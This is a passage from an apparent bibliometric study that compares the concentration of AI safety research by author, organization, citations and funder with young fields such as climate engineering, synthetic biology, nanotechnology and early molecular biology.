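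Färber and Tampakis also tested whether companies have a citation advantage in other fields. In electrical engineering, company papers averaged 7 citations and university papers 8, so the lead that company papers have in AI doesn't hold across science. Much of that lead comes from Google. The average for company papers in AI drops from 84 citations to 41 without Google, and to 24 without the three companies that published the most, which is still higher than the universities' 17. The frontier labs' lead in safety looks more like the pattern in other AI research than the one in engineering.

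### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

A comparison between AI safety and another field needs to use the same unit, period, corpus size, counting method and citation window for both. A mismatch in any of these can affect the result more than the real difference between the fields does.

Whether concentration is rising or falling can depend on the unit measured. In Nielsen and Andersen's data, citations became more concentrated among individuals, but the United States' share of the most-cited scientists fell, as did the shares of Harvard, MIT and Stanford. Among organizations, the result also depends heavily on which ones are counted. *Trends in the production of scientific data analysis resources* found a Gini coefficient of 0.91 for publications among institutions in MEDLINE, a medical database that includes many institutions that publish very rarely. The coefficient for staff among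 AI safety organizations is 0.50, but it covers only 66 specialist organizations.

Pooling different fields also adds some inequality, because biologists, for example, tend to cite more papers than mathematicians. Crespo, Li and Ruiz–Castillo (2013), in *The Measurement of the Effect on Citation Inequality*, counted five years of citations to each of 4.4 million articles. Differences in citation habits between 22 broad fields accounted for 14% of the inequality, so it is fairer to compare AI safety with a single field than with all of science.

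Measuring citation inequality requires deciding whether to count uncited papers. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), for example, leaves them out of its yearly Gini coefficients for computer science.

A short citation window (the time each paper has to collect citations) favors topics that suddenly become popular. Ioannidis, Bendavid and colleagues (2022) found in *Massive covidization of research citations and the citation elite* that 98 of the 100 most-cited papers published in 2020 and 2021 were about COVID-19. A new AI model could have a similar, if smaller, effect on a two-year count of citations to safety papers.

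A short window also creates inequality by chance. Suppose that 10,000 papers are equally good and each can expect one citation a year, but the citations arrive at random (a Poisson distribution). The top 1% is the 100 papers that happen to have the most:

| Time to collect citations | Average citations per paper | Share held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| About five weeks | 0.1 | 15% |
| One year | 1 | 4.4% |
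| 100 years | 100 | 1.3% |

The papers are identical in every row, and if citations were spread equally, the top 1% would receive 1% of them. After five weeks, chance alone gives the top 1% about as large a share as Nielsen and Andersen found for scientists in 2000. Chance explains little of their result because their figures cover years of citations, but it could explain a good deal of the inequality among safety papers that are a few months old.

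A small sample can have the opposite effect. If 100 of a field's 10,000 authors have 1,000 citations each and the rest have 10 each, the top 1% has 50% of the citations. In a random sample of 100 authors, the top 1% is one person. More than a third of such samples include none of the highly cited authors, and in those the top author has only 1% of the citations. The top author's average share over all possible samples is about 27%. AI safety is small and recent, so the two biases may partly cancel, but we would have to calculate them to know which is larger.

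One way to avoid both is to draw equal samples. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) took 20,000 random articles from 2000 to 2020 in each of five fields, including genetics and astrophysics, and divided each article's citations equally among its authors. The same design would work for AI safety with shorter periods and smaller samples. It would also need a fixed citation window.

In ETO's data, safety research, broadly defined, is no more concentrated in its largest producer than AI research as a whole. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the largest producer of AI research, published nearly 20,000 of about 1.2 million articles from 2017 to 2022, or 1.7%. Carnegie Mellon, the largest producer of safety research, published about 1.2% of safety articles from 2019 to 2024. The two figures are fairly comparable because both cover six years and count a joint paper in full for each institution,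 but the periods differ and ETO revised its affiliation data in between.

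## How concentrated other sciences were when young

A field with five research groups is bound to be more concentrated than one with five thousand, even if the five share the work equally. Established sciences are therefore a demanding standard for AI safety, most of whose conference papers are only a few years old. Fields measured when they were still new make a fairer comparison.

### How a field's network comes together

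The physicist Luís Bettencourt and the historian of science David Kaiser have looked for patterns that new fields share. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, applied the mathematics of epidemics to six of them. Researchers begin as susceptible to a new idea, become exposed when they meet someone who works on it, and turn infectious when they publish on it themselves. They recover by moving on to other topics. The average number of people whom one active researcher recruits is

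R₀ = β/γ

where β is the rate of effective contacts and γ is the rate at which people leave the topic. The estimates range from about 2 for prions (the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease) to 64 for cosmological inflation, a theory of the early universe.

The curves fit the growth in author numbers very well, but they can't show how concentrated a field was, because everyone at the same stage is interchangeable in the equations. One professor who trained every newcomer could produce the same curve as a hundred professors who trained a few each.

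Co-authorship networks contain more information about who works with whom. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, built them for eight fields, and Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, published the results in a journal. They followed the number of links between co-authors as each field grew. It closely matched

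links = A × (authors)ᵅ

where A is a constant and α is the densification exponent. If α is 1, the average number of co-authors stays the same as the field grows. If α is higher, the average rises by a factor of 2ᵅ⁻¹ whenever the number of authors doubles.

| Field | Authors by 2005 | Exponent α | Rise in links per author when the field doubles | Authors when the network came together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
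| Cosmological inflation | 3,410 | 1.38 | 30% | 114 |
| String theory | 25,022 | 1.36 | 28% | 915 |
| Cosmic strings | 2,292 | 1.21 | 16% | 228 |
| Quantum computing | 7,518 | 1.21 | 16% | 171 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 25,464 | 1.17 | 13% | 157 |
| Prions and scrapie | 14,620 | 1.12 | 9% | 61 |
| H5N1 influenza | 1,281 | 1.05 | 4% | 18 |
| Cold fusion | 1,637 | 0.99 | about 0 | never |

The last column, except for the cold fusion entry, comes from a follow-up paper, *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015). A new field starts as separate teams. As links between them accumulate, the teams merge until one "giant component" contains most of the authors. Seven of the nine fields in the follow-up reached this point before their thousandth author, while nanotechnology reached it at 1,460 authors and sustainability science at 6,285. Cold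 fusion, the supposed production of nuclear fusion at room temperature, never reached it despite 871 publications.

Bettencourt and Kaiser think shared concepts and techniques bring the teams together. The quantum computing network, for example, didn't become denser until new algorithms appeared in the mid-1990s. They also suggest that postdocs connect distant groups by moving every few years, and that physics networks become denser faster than biomedical ones because physics postdoc positions are shorter. They call this explanation preliminary, and say a merged network is probably necessary for a breakthrough but doesn't prove that one has occurred.

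Some of the author counts may be misprints. The follow-up lists 4,190 authors for carbon nanotubes, down from 25,464, although it covers six more years. The count for H5N1 influenza rose from 1,281 to 66,629. The exponents for both fields stayed exactly the same, which would be very unlikely if the databases had really changed so much.

A merged network isn't necessarily concentrated. *Scale-free identity* (2024) treats an exponent above 1 as a sign of cumulative advantage, but the exponent describes only an average. If every author's number of co-authors doubled, the average would double but the Gini coefficient would not change.

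Bettencourt and Kaiser find that when a field's collaboration network first comes together, it resembles a string of tight clusters, each with only a few links to the next. The estimate rests on noisy data, but it suggests that young fields normally depend on a few people who connect the clusters. Finding such people in AI safety would then be as much a sign of the field's youth as of any unusual dominance.

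### Where AI safety's network would fall

AI safety has probably passed the point at which a field's separate teams merge into one connected network. In the hand-picked canon of 200 papers, over 95% of the authors belong to one component of that network. Roytburg and Miller's corpus has about 9,600 authors whose papers matched only safety keywords, which is more than any of the nine fields needed to reach that point.

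Neither fact shows whether AI safety research has formed one connected co-authorship network, because the canon's selection favored papers that share authors, and a large field can remain split into separate groups. The canon's authors average at least eight co-authors each, whereas the nine fields came together at averages between about 1.7 and 4, but a high average doesn't guarantee a connected network. Two hundred papers by nine people each, with no author in common, would also give everyone eight co-authors, and the largest component would contain only nine people.

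No one has published a densification exponent for AI safety. Anyone with the author lists from the conference survey could estimate it by counting the distinct authors and pairs of co-authors up to each year. The exponent, α, is the slope of a log-log plot of pairs against authors.

Growth in team size could inflate the result. Suppose each early paper has four authors, each later one has nine, and nobody publishes twice. An early paper then adds six links, or 1.5 per author, while a later one adds 36, or four per author. The exponent would be above 1 even though no two papers were connected. An estimate for AI safety would have to adjust for team size.

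AI safety's exponent could be high or low. Bettencourt and Kaiser attribute the low exponent for H5N1 influenza to the field having grown out of public concern before it had distinctive methods. AI safety is also defined by a danger, and its methods range from philosophy to the study of neural networks, so its exponent could be low too. But its fellowships may raise the exponent, since they move newcomers between groups within months, much faster than a postdoc does.

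### Climate engineering and the "geoclique"

Climate engineering is the deliberate, large-scale manipulation of the Earth system to limit climate change. It includes removing carbon dioxide from the air and reflecting sunlight back into space, known as solar geoengineering or solar radiation management.

Critics have complained that a small group leads geoengineering research. Crikey, an Australian news site, put the scientists David Keith and Ken Caldeira at the center of the network and called them dominant voices in nearly every inquiry into the subject. The journalist Eli Kintisch had called the group the "geoclique". McKinnon (2020) used the word again in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, which criticized two prominent researchers for "heroically optimistic assumptions" about global cooperation.

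Climate engineering articles published up to 2011 don't look like the work of one clique. *A bibliometric analysis of climate engineering research* (Belter and Seidel, 2013) covers 750 articles published from 1988 to 2011 by 1,904 authors. The largest component of the co-authorship network held only 54% of the authors, compared with about 80% typically, even though authors had 14 co-authors on average. Researchers on ocean fertilization were densely connected, while those on solar geoengineering worked in fairly separate groups. The most prolific author in the largest component had 39 articles, or 5% of the corpus, but that count could be too high because Belter and Seidel didn't separate people with the same name.

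Solar geoengineering by itself was more concentrated. Oldham, Szerszynski and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping the landscape of climate engineering*, found 825 publications from 1971 to 2013, of which 193 were only about solar geoengineering. The American National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) leads both lists:

| Organization | Solar geoengineering publications | Share of the 193 |
|---|---|---|
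| NCAR | 21 | 11% |
| Max Planck Institute | 17 | 9% |
| Rutgers | 16 | 8% |
| UK Met Office | 13 | 7% |
| Carnegie's Department of Global Ecology | 12 | 6% |
| University of Leeds | 12 | 6% |

The top three took part in at most 28% of the publications, and fewer if they wrote some together. In climate engineering as a whole, NCAR has 30 publications, or 4%. Caldeira, who worked at the Carnegie department, ranks first among authors of solar geoengineering papers, which gives the critics some support. But their complaint is mainly about who advises governments, which paper counts measure poorly. Counting who testified at inquiries and who wrote the official reports would test the complaint better.

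Like AI safety, climate engineering is hard to define as a field. Oldham and colleagues found 532 publications up to 2011, and at least 208 of them are missing from Belter and Seidel's 750, although both groups set out to cover the same subject. The difference comes partly from search methods and partly from how much research on soils and oceans each search picked up.

#### Two pictures of the funders

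Acknowledgments suggest that the main funders are public. Oldham and colleagues rank the US National Science Foundation (NSF) first, followed by Britain's Natural Environment Research Council and the European Commission. They rank funders by number of papers, not amount of money, and only 34% of the records from 2008 onwards have any funding information.

Adding up dollars gives a different answer for solar geoengineering. *Funding for solar geoengineering from 2008 to 2018*, by Necheles, Burns and colleagues, lists projects funded specifically for solar geoengineering. *Geoengineering Is Moving Out of the Margins. Who’s Funding This Controversial Field?*, which uses Harvard's data, reports $18 million from foundations and $7 million from governments in North America, so foundations supplied 72% of the North American total. Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, likewise says that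 for many years the money was mainly philanthropic and came from a few actors, mostly in the United States.

Both pictures can be accurate. A climate scientist may write a paper on solar geoengineering while funded by a general NSF grant that no list of geoengineering projects includes. Some have no grant for the work. One researcher said he did his work for an international comparison of climate models "on nights and weekends". Most of the private money also went to policy and regulation, which may produce fewer scientific papers. AI safety has the same split. Coefficient Giving dominates philanthropic funding, but few conference papers name it as a funder.

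Coefficient was one of the donors. In 2017, under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it recommended $2.5 million over five years for a Harvard program that Keith helped lead (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Bill Gates and the Hewlett and Sloan foundations also supported the program. Coefficient's grant is at most 10% of the North American total. Keith also co-wrote the list of funded projects, so in this field, too, some of the best figures on who funds the research come from people who receive the funding.

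One new donor can quickly change the shares in such a small field. The Salata Institute (2024), at Harvard, puts worldwide funding for solar geoengineering research at about $95 million from 2008 to 2021, or $7 million a year. The Quadrature Climate Foundation later planned to give $40 million over three years, or about $13 million a year, according to Scientific American's *Canceled Experiment to Block the Sun Won’t Stop Rich Donors from Trying*.

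Newer money may also spread the work more widely. SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026) describes a rapid rise in funding, and the Degrees Initiative has spent or committed $8.2 million for researchers in 27 developing countries. But growth doesn't necessarily displace the early leaders. SRM360 reports that the University of Chicago program Keith now leads expects another $14.6 million over three years. The Heinrich Böll Foundation (2026), which opposes solar geoengineering, argues that the rise in funding did much to bring the idea into mainstream policy discussions. Critics of Coefficient's influence make a similar argument about AI safety.

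### Public money in synthetic biology and nanotechnology

Synthetic biology applies engineering methods to living things, for example by assembling standard pieces of DNA. *Synthetic Biology* (Oldham, Hall and Burton, 2012) used Web of Science data to map the field's institutions, researchers and funders, in order to inform negotiations under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity. Like the climate engineering study, it was meant to show who was active in a field before governments decided how to regulate it.

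In *Mapping the Emergence of Synthetic Biology*, Raimbault, Cointet and Joly (2016) combined output, impact and network position to identify a leading core of mostly American scientists. Any ranking will produce a top group, so this core doesn't by itself imply that the rest of the field did little.

They also found that the field had been stabilizing since 2010, judging by its proportion of newcomers and the structure of its collaborations, even though publications were still growing exponentially. AI safety has probably not reached that stage, since many outsiders have joined it recently.

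Raimbault and colleagues describe "synthetic biology" as an umbrella term that helped researchers from four different approaches attract resources. "AI safety" may work the same way. If a new label brings in money, some people will adopt it for work they were already doing, and the measured concentration will fall even though the same people are doing the same work.

Several European governments funded synthetic biology at once. *Tracking the emergence of synthetic biology* reports over £200 million from Britain by 2015, an estimated €86 million from the European Union between 2007 and 2013, and a ten-year Dutch investment of €60 million. The British money came through more than one research council. A scientist rejected by one of these funders could apply to another.

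Nanotechnology grew on a much larger scale. Bettencourt and Kaiser counted 521,075 publications by 333,990 authors from 1990 to 2010 and found an exponent of 1.36. In the United States, the National Nanotechnology Initiative has coordinated the spending of many federal agencies since 2001.

Funding may also have affected how much each newcomer produced. In their study of six fields, Bettencourt and colleagues compared new papers with new authors in each year:

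new papers = C × (new authors)ᵖ

When the number of new authors doubled, the number of new papers grew 2.5-fold in carbon nanotube research (scaling exponent p = 1.32) but only 1.7-fold in prion research (p = 0.78). One suggested explanation for the high exponent for nanotubes is heavy funding and media attention. More productive established authors could have written many of the additional papers, so rapid recruitment doesn't guarantee that newcomers' share of papers will rise.

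Public funding, like regranting in AI safety, makes it unclear what counts as one funder. If a government funds a whole field equally through five agencies, the HHI is 1 when we count the government as one funder and 0.2 when we count each agency separately.

### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

Early molecular biology is the best-known case of a private foundation playing a leading role in a young science. Warren Weaver, a mathematician, became director of natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932. He steered its money towards biologists who used the methods of physics and chemistry, and he introduced the name "molecular biology" in the foundation's report for 1938.

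Historians disagree about how much this shaped the science. In 1976, Robert Kohler presented Weaver as a new kind of manager who chose a direction and then looked for people to pursue it. Kohler's later work emphasized partnership, with foundation officers depending on scientists for ideas and advice, and scientists learning to describe their plans in terms that suited the foundation.

Pnina Abir-Am challenged the foundation's reputation in 1982, arguing that Weaver's program favored instruments and techniques from physics, along with established authorities, over new biological ideas. One of her main examples was an institute that Joseph Needham and his colleagues wanted to set up in Cambridge, which the foundation declined to build. She thought the foundation's support for tools was a poor reason to credit it with the discoveries that made molecular biology famous.

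The two historians are partly describing different kinds of influence. A funder can strongly affect which instruments laboratories own and which proposals people write, yet deserve little credit for the eventual breakthroughs. It can also hold a field back by refusing to fund some work. Credit is hard to assign for Max Perutz's protein research in Cambridge, for example, which had Rockefeller support before the war and got its own unit from Britain's Medical Research Council in 1947. Early private money may have kept the work alive, or a public funder might have stepped in sooner without it.

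Abir-Am's argument relies on failed proposals, which never appear in acknowledgments or lists of grants. A comparable history of Coefficient Giving would need records of its rejected applications and, ideally, of projects people abandoned because they expected rejection. Without those records, we can estimate how much of the field it paid for, but we can't tell how different the field would have been under other funders.

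### The fields side by side

The table compares AI safety with the young fields. A dash means there is no comparable figure. In the shares of authors and organizations, a joint paper counts in full for each author or organization on it.

| Field and period | Papers | Top author | Top organization | Authors in largest component | Main funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate engineering, 1988–2011 (Belter and Seidel) | 750 | 5% | – | 54% | – |
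| Climate engineering, 1971–2013 (Oldham and colleagues) | 825 | – | 4% | – | Public agencies, by acknowledgments |
| Solar geoengineering only, to 2013 | 193 | – | 11% | – | Foundations, by dollars in North America |
| Synthetic biology, to about 2015 | – | – | – | – | Public agencies in Europe |
| Nanotechnology, 1990–2010 | 521,075 | – | – | – | Governments |
| Molecular biology, 1930s | – | – | – | – | Rockefeller Foundation, share unknown |
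| AI safety, phrase search, 1995–2025 | 608 | 4% | 4% | – | – |
| AI safety, conferences, 2019–2026 | about 2,300 | – | 5% | – | Open Philanthropy credited on 5% of papers |
| AI safety, hand-picked canon, 2015–2025 | 200 | – | – | over 95% | – |

The closest match is between the climate engineering papers and the AI safety papers that Azmi and colleagues found with a phrase search. The two sets are similar in size, and both come mainly from keyword searches of large databases over several decades. The top author has 5% of the papers in one field and 4% in the other, and the top organization has 4% in both. By this measure, AI safety is about as concentrated as climate engineering was. But the phrase search misses nearly all of the frontier labs' work, so the result applies only to AI safety papers that use the term in their titles, abstracts or keywords.

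The conference papers are a better guide to technical research. Solar geoengineering is the natural comparison because it is also a narrow technical area that grew suddenly, with 177 of its 193 publications appearing in 2008 or later. NCAR's 11% share in solar geoengineering is more than twice Google DeepMind's 5% share in the conference papers.

The difference in corpus size doesn't explain this gap. A random sample of 193 conference papers would include about nine with a Google DeepMind author on average, and more than 15 only about one time in fifty, whereas NCAR has 21. AI safety might still have been as concentrated when it was equally small. The survey found 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023, so the fairest comparison would use organizations' shares from those years.

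The figures for the largest component can't support a conclusion, because Belter and Seidel tried to collect every relevant article, whereas the canon is a selection.

The comparison of funders is even weaker, because some figures count acknowledgments and others count money. We can't compare Coefficient's share with the largest funder's share in any field in the table. The evidence on solar geoengineering and molecular biology suggests that it is not unusual for a young field to rely heavily on private foundations, though it may be unusual for one philanthropy to provide so much of the field's dedicated money.

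### Researchers who sell what they study

The other fields had commercial interests too. Research on carbon nanotubes grew rapidly from 1991, after Sumio Iijima of the Japanese company NEC found a new way to make them. In climate engineering, Oldham and colleagues identified 244 inventors on patents. About 22 of them had also written papers in the corpus, and this group dominates the patent filings. The company with the most filings, Global Research Technologies, was a venture by Columbia University researchers Klaus Lackner and Allen Wright to capture carbon dioxide from the air.

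The two fields differ, however, in the kinds of organizations that publish the most. The six organizations with the most publications on solar geoengineering are research institutes, universities and a national weather service, and none of them does geoengineering commercially. In AI safety, the three organizations with the most papers in the canon are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build and sell the systems that much of the research is about. These companies also have more safety citations than the universities.

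How much a group's share matters depends on whether others could do the same work. If NCAR had stopped working on solar geoengineering, other groups could have run similar simulations. In 2011, a team proposed a standard set of experiments so that researchers could compare results across climate models. If a frontier lab stops publishing on how it trains its own models, nobody outside can fully replace that work. A lab with 5% of the papers could therefore be harder to replace than an institute with 11%.

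AI safety research depends only partly on these labs. Most of the conference papers have no author from any of them, outsiders can study released models, and competing labs can study similar problems in their own systems. The field depends on the labs most for questions about unreleased models and about how training shapes behavior.

Drug research would be a closer precedent than any of the four young sciences, because manufacturers run many of the trials of their own products. To compare it with AI safety, we would need to know what fraction of each field's papers study a product that only its maker could have tested.
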